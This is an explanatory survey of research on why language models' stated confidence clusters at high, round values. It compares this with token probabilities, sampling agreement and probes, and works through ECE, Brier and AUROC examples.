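# Why language models rarely state intermediate confidence

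## What a confidence report is and how it is judged

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Besides answering a question, it can state how confident it is in the answer, either as a number ("95% confident", "0.8") or in words ("almost certain"). Most researchers call this verbalized confidence; a plainer name is stated confidence. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) collected 53 papers on it in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found none from before 2022.

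A company can use the number to pick out doubtful answers and send them to a human or a stronger model. This requires only the text of the reply, so it works even with the many commercial services that don't expose the model's inner workings. But models mostly report one of a few values, usually close to the top of the scale, and seldom anything in the middle.

### One answer, four readings

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B for the capital of Cao Wei, a third-century Chinese state. The model correctly answered Luoyang. When they asked in a follow-up prompt how likely the answer was to be correct, the model wrote 0.95, which a user would read as "95% confident". The three other common ways to read a model's uncertainty don't need a follow-up question.

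One confidence signal is the probability of the answer tokens. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because the product has more factors. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36 and a corrected value of 0.71. For "Luoyang" the corrected value was 0.47, half the stated figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. Its weakness is that it measures the probability of a particular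 wording rather than of a fact. Any probability assigned to the Chinese characters for Luoyang is not counted toward the Latin spelling, though both name the same city.

Agreement over repeated samples gets round that problem. The experimenter puts the same question to the model several more times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how many new answers match the original. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, write it as

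s = (1/K) · Σ 1(the answer matches sample k),

where 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They used K = 3, so s could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The hope is that a model without the relevant fact will scatter its answers. Sometimes it doesn't. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors in their test of 99 trivia questions, and on four of them all three extra samples repeated the error; the same happened on two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

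The last reading comes from inside the model, through a probe. This is a small, often linear, classifier that researchers train on the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) to predict whether an answer will be right. In the Cao Wei example, one probe used the activations at the last token of the question, before any answer existed, and gave 0.23. Another used those at the last token of the answer and gave 0.00 for one wording of the correct answer and 0.92 for another, so internal readings are not a definitive measure of confidence either.

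In a hybrid method called P(True), the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". For Luoyang, that probability was 1.00.

Cao Wei is a single case that Xia and colleagues chose to display. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same items and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. Those items were hard for the models (Google's small Gemma-3-4B got 16% right), and the gap may differ on easy ones. Still, the two measures are clearly not interchangeable. Below, "internal confidence" means confidence measured by token probability, agreement or a probe, not the number the model writes.

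Unlike the others, the written number is text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) explains that a "95" is one draw from a probability distribution over digits. The reader of the reply doesn't see the rest of that distribution. The report can also be in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Spelling out the ranges is sensible because people use such words loosely. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

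### Scoring the reports

A single answer can't show whether a confidence of 0.95 was appropriate, because calibration is a property of many reports. If a model is well calibrated, about 45 in 100 of the answers it gives at 0.45 are right. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user tell which answers to doubt. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, needs a separate measure.

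Ten invented answers are enough to show how the usual scores work.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.9025 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 |
| 8 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.6400 |
| 9 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.6400 |
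| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.0900 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Five answers stand at 0.95 and four of them are right, a gap of 0.15. At 0.80 two of four are right, a gap of 0.30. The lone answer at 0.30 is wrong, which makes another gap of 0.30. So

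ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.225.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and it requires no bins. Here it is the average of the last column, 2.3625 / 10, or about 0.236. Lower is better for both scores. The single confident mistake in row 5 accounts for 38% of the Brier total.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, of which 14 are in the correct order and 8 are ties, so AUROC is (14 + 4) / 24 = 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering every report by ten points would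 change the ECE but not AUROC.

Replacing all ten reports with 0.60, the overall accuracy, lowers ECE to zero, a perfect score. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is tied, and the Brier score rises only from 0.236 to 0.240. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

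ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.95 gives about 0.27 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. Xia and colleagues showed the problem with ECE in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. A predictor that output 0.5 every time got an ECE of 0.00, the same as an oracle that always had the right outcome. In the same simulation, a predictor that used only the difficulty of the question and ignored the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83, so a model can get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

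ECE is an even worse measure when reports are concentrated. Dai and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond 0–100* that when two or three values account for nearly all the reports, most bins are sparse or empty, so the estimate becomes unreliable. In the table above, for example, seven of the ten equal-width bins are empty and one contains a single answer.

Which of the four readings has the highest AUROC depends on the model. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence reached 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. In small open models, probes can do better than stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Cacioli on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, in which probes of the models' activations reached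 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance.

### Three patterns that look alike

Complaints that models "only ever say 95" run together three different things.

Ceiling saturation means that most reports are at or near the top of the scale, whether the answer is right or wrong. In Cacioli's small models, for example, more than 90% of reports were near the maximum. Saturation reduces discrimination. If wrong answers get the same 95 as right ones, AUROC falls toward 0.5.

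Round-number clustering means that reports fall on a few familiar values. Dai and Wang call it discretization and speak of "round-number anchors"; in the six models they tested, the three most common values covered at least 78% of reports. Clustering can occur without saturation, as when reports are spread evenly over 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and reports such as 93, 96, 97 and 98 are saturated without being round. People also round, saying 50 when they mean 47, and Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners take multiples of five as approximate. If a report would otherwise match the true chance, rounding it to the nearest multiple of five shifts it by at most 0.025 and adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Using so few of the round numbers, and the wrong ones, worsens a model's score much more.

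Polarisation means that confidence reports cluster at very high and very low values, with few in between. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found it in Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose reported confidence on four-option questions was either near 25% or between 80 and 100%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the model in effect reported either that it was guessing or that it was sure. The benchmark counts refusals as 25%, which could have produced the lower cluster, but the Gemini 3 models hardly ever refused.

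"Binary confidence" strictly means only polarisation. A model that reports 95 for everything has a different fault, since it is closer to using one confidence level than two, and a remedy for one fault may not help with the other.

### What would make a favourite value an attractor

Calling 95 an attractor, a value that pulls a model's reports towards it, is a stronger claim than calling it common. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a quantity changes step by step according to a rule, x(next) = f(x). A value is a fixed point if the rule leaves it unchanged. A fixed point is an attractor if the quantity also returns to it after a disturbance and reaches it from many starting points. Under the rule f(x) = 0.95 + 0.5 × (x − 0.95), a quantity that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.75, then 0.85, then 0.90, and on towards 0.95. Under the rule f(x) = x, a quantity that starts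 at 0.95 stays there, but one that starts at 0.55 also stays where it is. Someone who saw the quantity only at 0.95 could not tell which of the two rules it was following.

A histogram of confidence reports can show that a model gives some values more often than others, but not that it returns to those values, just as a loaded die lands on six too often without returning to it. A confidence report is also a single number given after one answer, with no sequence of steps. Calling a value an attractor therefore makes sense only once someone specifies what plays the part of time, whether turns of a conversation, a series of altered prompts or steps of training.

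Research on other model behaviour shows what evidence for an attractor could look like. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns and tracked the replies as points in a space of text meanings. Each model's debates drifted to their own region, even when the researchers replaced the supporter and opposer roles with neutral ones or repeated selected runs with new random seeds. Ko and Geiping still call these basins only "attractor-like", by analogy. Papers on stated confidence mostly don't go that far. They write of concentration, anchors, ceilings or saturation, which all describe a distribution. Calling such a pattern an attractor is an interpretation that still needs evidence. Three tests follow from the definition.

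If a model's reports of 95 reflect more than habit, they should return to that value after a disturbance. An experimenter might lower the model's confidence, for example by planting a low figure earlier in the conversation, then remove that influence and ask again over several turns. A drift back to 95 would count as evidence of more than habit, while reports that stayed low would show that 95 was only a habit.

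Many prompts and starting points should also lead to an attractor. Xia and colleagues have a case that seems to fit. Qwen2.5-14B reported 0.95 on a chemistry question about the anode under all ten wordings of the instruction to answer. But its answer was the same each time, and correct, so a good measure of confidence would also have given steady reports. A more informative test would vary the questions until internal confidence ranged from low to high, and check whether the reports still settled on the same value. In a contrasting case from the same work, Mistral-123B, a large open model from the French company Mistral, switched between 1.00 and 0.00 as the instructions changed, even though the question and the meaning of the answer stayed fixed. That might reflect two attractors, or equally a random choice between two values the model tends to report.

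Finally, the value should survive training that penalises it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and its reports stayed clustered on a few high values even as ECE improved. This is the most suggestive of the three results, but the same paper gives a rival explanation. This kind of reinforcement learning learns only from outputs the model samples, so a confidence of 0.4 that is almost never sampled is almost never rewarded. Persistence suggests a pull only if the training sampled the other values and the reports still returned to the old ones.

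## What values models report

Dai and Wang's baseline experiment provides the most detailed data on which numbers models report. They gave six models three sets of questions: 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K; and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The sampling temperature was zero, so the model wrote its most probable token at every step.

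| Model | Most common value | Share of reports at that value | Accuracy at that value | Share of the top three values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |
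| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |

The scale has 101 values, and no model used more than 28 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two commercial frontier models in the test, reported 100 on more than two-thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those.

These reports are saturated and clustered on round numbers. Every model's most common value is 90 or higher, and multiples of five make up between 89% and 97% of each model's reports. The reports are not polarised, since Dai and Wang found that the 5th and 95th percentiles of each model's reports were never more than about 12 points apart. If that gap is 12 points for GPT-5.2 and its most common report is 95, at most about one in twenty of its reports can be below the low eighties.

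A model that reports only a few confidence values can still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model only ever writes 95 or 85, and gives 95 to 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is then 0.80, with 0.64 from pairs in the correct order and 0.16 from ties. Dai and Wang's six models scored between 0.74 and 0.88. The problem is that the stated values can be far from the model's actual accuracy. If this model is right 80% of the time overall, only half of the answers it marks 85 are right.

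The most common value also seems to depend little on how hard the questions are. Each model's most common value was the same on all three question sets. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% on MMLU to 70% on TruthfulQA, while the share of its reports at 100 rose slightly, from 66% to 70%. Dai and Wang conclude that the value works as a default output.

The paper's exact figures may be unreliable. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of GSM8K right, which is low for such a model on school arithmetic, and any marking errors would make the models look more overconfident than they were. For all six models, accuracy on answers given the most common confidence value falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more to TruthfulQA, which would be a strange coincidence. The paper also gives the entropy of Gemini's reports, a measure of how spread out they are, as 0.95 bits, but a distribution with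 68.4% on one value and 92.1% on three must have an entropy of at least about 1.37 bits. The concentration of reports on a few values is less doubtful, because other researchers have found it with other models and questions.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that five GPT and Llama models also reported very high confidence in many of their answers. The researchers also asked the models for separate confidence figures for the facts and the reasoning behind each answer, then multiplied the two. The products were lower and more spread out than the direct reports. This is partly arithmetic, since two reports of 95% multiply to about 90%, but it also means that the direct reports were higher than the models' own figures for the parts would allow.

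### Small models at the ceiling

Saturation is more extreme in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that, averaged over the models, more than 60% of reports would be 95 or higher. The average was 91.7%, and the lowest for any model was 72.4%. Most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. Two of the models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, never reported confidence below 50 in more than 500 replies.

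The reports were correspondingly poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68. Only the small share of reports below the ceiling allowed any ranking. Cacioli points out that rescaling cannot separate the rest, because a rule that turns one 95 into 70 turns every 95 into 70.

Cacioli also ran each model through a validity screen adapted from clinical questionnaires, and all seven failed. This result is weaker evidence than the ceiling rates, because the screen counts every report of 50 or more as "high" and rejects a model if over 95% of its reports fall on one side of 50. A model that used 60 for doubtful answers and 95 for safe ones would also fail.

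The models' stated confidence contained some information about which questions were hard. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' confidence on each question, the average correlated with the question's difficulty at 0.50. This correlation comes from the written numbers, so they retain some of the information, though it takes an average over several models to see it. Cacioli's interpretation, that the models carry this information but lose it when they write the number, is therefore a little too strong.

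A second prompt replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes, and accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% for five of the seven models. This may be because the prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" without first asking for an answer. The result is weak evidence about whether words work better than numbers.

Cacioli tested small models with one short prompt and always took the most probable token, so the 91.7% describes that setup. Cacioli also cites other work in which the larger Gemma 3 27B gave more graded reports.

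### Numbers, hedges and "I don't know"

A small model whose numerical confidence ratings saturate can still express doubt in other forms. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) showed this with 450 very short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and the model has to decide whether it is in the blue one. The clues determine the answer in 150 of the stories and leave it open in the other 300, where any certain reply is a mistake.

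Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, responded to all the stories in three formats. In the first, it completed a sentence, and another model judged whether the wording was certain ("is") or uncertain ("might be"). The second allowed it to reply "I don't know", and the third asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5. When the clues determined the answer, Qwen3-4B consistently expressed certainty in every format. When they didn't, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of stories when completing a sentence, 27% when allowed to abstain and 80% when giving a score.

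The 80% is striking because the test was lenient. Only a 5 counted as certain, so a 4 would have passed. In the stories it got wrong, the model gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, so sampling more replies would hardly have changed the result.

But the prompts differed in more than the format of the answer. The abstention prompt told the model when to abstain, whereas the numeric prompt asked for a score before the model had given any answer. A 5 might mean "I am sure the pencil is in the blue box" or "I am sure of what the clues allow". The experiment also tested only one model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It is good evidence that a model's numeric score can fail to reflect doubt that the same model expresses in a sentence, but the size of the difference may not carry over to other models or prompts.

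### Hard tests and easy tests

A model whose reported confidence stays near 90% is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If it always reports 90%, it is 50 points overconfident on a test where it gets 40% right and 8 points underconfident on one where it gets 98% right. Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The usual explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which can happen without vanity or wishful thinking.

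*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a pre-registered study, found the effect in eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all the tests, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence and 36% accuracy. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it averaged 79% confidence and 93% accuracy. There were only 86 puzzle questions, but most of the other models that did badly on them were also overconfident on the puzzles and underconfident on the reading questions.

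Michael and colleagues present the effect as new in AI, although *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had already compared confidence and accuracy at three levels of difficulty. Their results agree with those of the later *Beyond Confidence* (2026), where the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on hard tasks than on standard ones for all twelve models. A Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident to 19.6 points overconfident, and a GPT model from 10.8 points overconfident to 37.2. The commercial models did better than most of the small ones, but all of them were overconfident on the hard tasks.

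The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is largest for small models on very hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B got 16% right, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 94%. This pattern disappeared on four easier benchmarks, where stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability.

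Different tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and reports the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the correct report is known. On average, the models reported 34% for the one-year margin, when the actual probability was just under 10%, and 81% for the twenty-year margin, when it was 92%.

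The researchers then measured how fast overconfidence grows as the question gets harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged about 80%, hardly changed with the margin. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

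LifeEval is also an exception to the pattern of high, round reports. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, close to their accuracy of 54.2%. Multiples of five made up all of GPT-4o's reports but only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about the share expected if it didn't favor round numbers. Models can clearly report values in the middle of the scale, but on true-or-false trivia Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99% confidence with 85% accuracy.

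The difference may arise because LifeEval questions are openly about chance. Nobody can know when a stranger will die, and the reasoning models could estimate the odds as they would any other quantity. A trivia question has a definite answer, so the model has to judge whether it knows that answer. Some models may also have recalled the odds from memory. An automated check found strong signs of specific life-table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 72% of DeepSeek-R1's. Good calibration on LifeEval is therefore weak evidence that these models can assess their own knowledge.

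### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting questions are also explicitly about chance, but researchers who work on them often complain of the opposite fault, that models hedge towards 50%. The number in a forecast is instead the probability that an event will happen, so 3% expresses as much confidence as 97%, and a model with no information about a yes-or-no question might reasonably report 50%.

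*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For outcomes that came true, the models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities close to 100%, even when the market price was nearly that high. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave higher probabilities than the market at around 50–60%, but lower ones near 100%. These results are hard to interpret because they cover only outcomes that came true, and a forecaster who knows less than the market will also give those outcomes lower probabilities, even without hedging.

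*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 hedges explicitly. The model was estimating whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive. It calculated a chance of more than 99% for any given week, but then wrote that it would "shave the probability from 98% to 97%" to allow for unknowns. Such hedges barely worsen a forecast's expected score. If the true chance is 99%, reporting 97% instead of 98% adds 0.0003 to the expected Brier score.

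If models generally hedged, pushing their forecasts away from 50% should improve them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested this by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast, ln(p / (1 − p)), by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.90 into 0.98. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Each starting forecast was an average of several, and averaging tends to pull forecasts towards 50%, so the correction was more likely than usual to help.

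Other results point to overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of prediction-market questions settled after the models' training. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), frontier models were systematically overconfident on its 300 questions, and most scored worse than they would have by always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of events that happen.

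The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four frontier models made similar predictions for 104 football matches but differed sharply in calibration. The direction of the error depends on the model and on where the questions come from, so the evidence doesn't support a general pull towards 50%.

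### Hedging words in free text

Models have many words for partial confidence, such as "perhaps", "probably" and "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses different hedges for different levels of internal confidence. They deliberately ignored what the words mean to people. A model might use "perhaps" when it is nearly sure, but a user could still learn to read it correctly if the model was consistent.

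The study tested 13 models on 11 datasets, with instructions to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. It measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of resampled replies that did not contradict it. A hedge's score is the average confidence across all sentences that contain it. For example, if "probably" appears in two sentences, and one in ten new replies contradicts the first and three in ten contradict the second, its score is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8.

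The scores for different hedges were close together. Their standard deviation divided by their mean ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across models, and was lowest for two of the newest, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the average score is 0.8, a ratio of 0.08 means that a typical hedge's score is only about 0.06 from the average. Internal confidence ran from 0 to 1 on most tasks, so the scores weren't close because the models were equally sure of everything.

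The ranking of the hedges was more stable across datasets than their scores, but mostly because Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as a separate category. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.88 with the unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedged therefore gives much more reliable information than which hedge it chose.

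Larger models did somewhat better. The scores of their hedges formed several distinct peaks, while those of smaller models mostly formed one large peak with a few minor ones. But all the peaks lay within a narrow range of internal confidence. When a model uses many different hedges, readers can get the impression that it has a finely graded scale of confidence, which most models don't have.

### Where a second pole appears

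When models put a number on their confidence in their own answers, the numbers mostly cluster near the top of the scale. A second cluster near zero is rare, partly because very low confidence in one's own choice is often incoherent. On a true-or-false question, confidence below 50% would mean that the other answer was the better choice. With four options, the best one must have a probability of at least 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the clearest case of a second cluster in numeric reports, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that this lower cluster lies at about 25%.

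Mazzaccara and colleagues found that when a story's clues left the question open, Qwen3-4B's rate of abstaining by replying "I don't know" was close to either 0 or 1, with little in between. Their method may have produced some of this split. They always took the model's most probable reply, and a single reply either abstains or doesn't, so the rate for a story could only be 0 or 1. For the sentence format, they used token probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and the probability of "might" or "could" clustered only near 1.

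A low number also makes sense when a model rates an answer it didn't choose. Michael and colleagues had models rate prepared answers, about half of them false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 60%, and every report was a multiple of five. That average would fit ratings near 100 for true answers and near 0 for false ones, but it would also fit frequent reports of 60. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% on the same answers, so it stayed near the top of the scale even though many of them were false.

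## When extreme confidence is the right answer

A model can be right to report few intermediate confidence values. If it can identify which of its answers are right, it should report 1 for those and 0 for the others, because a report of 0.6 would hide that information. On this view, models rarely report intermediate values because they can usually identify whether their answers are right.

Two imaginary worlds show when this objection holds. In both, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. In world A, it gets the same 60 right on every attempt and always misses the other 40. If it can distinguish the two groups and reports 1 for the 60 and 0 for the 40, its ECE and Brier score are both 0, the best possible. If it instead reports 0.6 for every answer, its ECE is still 0, but its Brier score is 0.24, as in the earlier example with ten answers.

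In world B, the model has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It does best by reporting 0.6 every time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Reporting 0.95 every time raises the expected score to 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625.

The objection justifies polarised reports much better than it justifies saturated ones. Even in world A, 40 of the 100 reports should be 0. A model that reports 0.95 for every answer also scores 0.3625 there, because the Brier score of a constant report depends only on how many answers are right.

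### The three parts of the Brier score

A formula from weather forecasting, which Murphy published in 1973, splits the Brier score into three parts. Take all the answers that share one reported value p, and let q be the fraction of them that are right. Their average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the cost of reporting the wrong number. The term q(1 − q) is the cost of giving right and wrong answers the same number, and it is zero only if the answers at that value are all right or all wrong. The remaining step, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through, is to average over the reported values. With w as the share of answers at each value and a as the overall accuracy, the result is

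Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

Forecasters call Σ w(p − q)² reliability, although lower is better. Resolution, Σ w(q − a)², is larger when accuracy differs more from one reported value to another. Uncertainty, a(1 − a), depends only on overall accuracy. That is 0.6 in both worlds, so uncertainty is 0.24 in both. ECE uses the same gaps between p and q as reliability but, as *Beyond Confidence* points out, takes their absolute size instead of squaring them. It leaves out resolution.

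| World | Reports | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A | 0.95 if right, 0.80 if wrong | 0.35 | 1 | 0.2575 | 0.24 | 0.2575 |
| A or B | always 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A or B | always 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| B | 1 for 60 random answers, 0 for the rest | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 |

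Reporting sixty ones and forty zeros gives a Brier score of 0 in world A and 0.48 in world B, so you can't tell from the reports alone whether the extreme confidence is justified. The two sets of reports with an ECE of 0.35 also differ in how much relabelling can improve them. If a model reports 0.95 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones, a user can relabel those values as 1 and 0 and get a perfect score. If it always reports 0.95, relabelling can lower the score only to 0.24.

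The 0.24 in world B is the lowest expected Brier score possible there. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if an answer has probability p of being right, given everything the model's internal state holds about the question and the answer, the expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p). That state includes the answer the model has just written. If it also contained evidence of an error in the working, p would be lower for that attempt, and the model could report low confidence even on a question it usually gets right. The success rate over many attempts is therefore not always the best confidence to report for a single one.

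### Which world models live in

Real questions lie between the two worlds. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) used about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, to estimate how often models get each question right. The success rates fitted a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is average accuracy.

At an accuracy of 0.6, this curve is U-shaped. About 30% of questions have a success rate above 0.9, 13% have one below 0.1, and the other 57% fall in between. A model that reported each question's success rate as its confidence would give answers between 0.1 and 0.9 more than half the time, and its Brier score would be 0.12, halfway between the best scores in worlds A and B.

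The U shape was more pronounced in better models, so extreme confidence may become more appropriate as models improve. The curve may also understate how extreme any one model's success rates are, because Sida Wang pooled answers from models of similar accuracy. If one model always solves a problem and another never does, the pooled success rate is 0.5.

Other results also show a mixture of consistent and varied outcomes. Wang and colleagues computed raw training targets from 50 answers per question, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), an average of 42% of the groups of repeated attempts at a task had identical outcomes during an agent's training, but the share ranged from 10% to 90%. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulators, GPT-5.1 attempted 200 questions four times each. It got 21% right every time, 20% wrong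 every time, and 59% right only some of the time.

Testing each question only a few times exaggerates the share of questions that a model always or never gets right. A question with a true success rate of 0.9 has a 66% chance of being answered correctly four times out of four. But a mix of right and wrong answers proves that the success rate is neither 0 nor 1, so at least 59% of the questions in the GPT-5.1 test had a success rate somewhere in between.

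Sampling temperature matters too. On a code-reasoning test, Sida Wang found that results varied more between questions than between repeated answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.2, and less at 0.8. At a temperature of zero, which Dai and Wang used for their baseline results, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so its answer to each question is either always right or always wrong, as in world A. Someone with the answer key could then report a confidence of 1 or 0 for each answer and always be correct, but the model doesn't have the key.

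### Agreement without knowledge

A model that gives the same answer every time may be repeating the same mistake. Suppose that in world A it gives one fixed wrong answer to each of the 40 questions it can't do. Agreement between samples is then 1 on all 100 questions. If the model reported that agreement as its confidence, its Brier score would be 0.40, much worse than the 0.24 it would get by always reporting 0.6.

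Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's errors.

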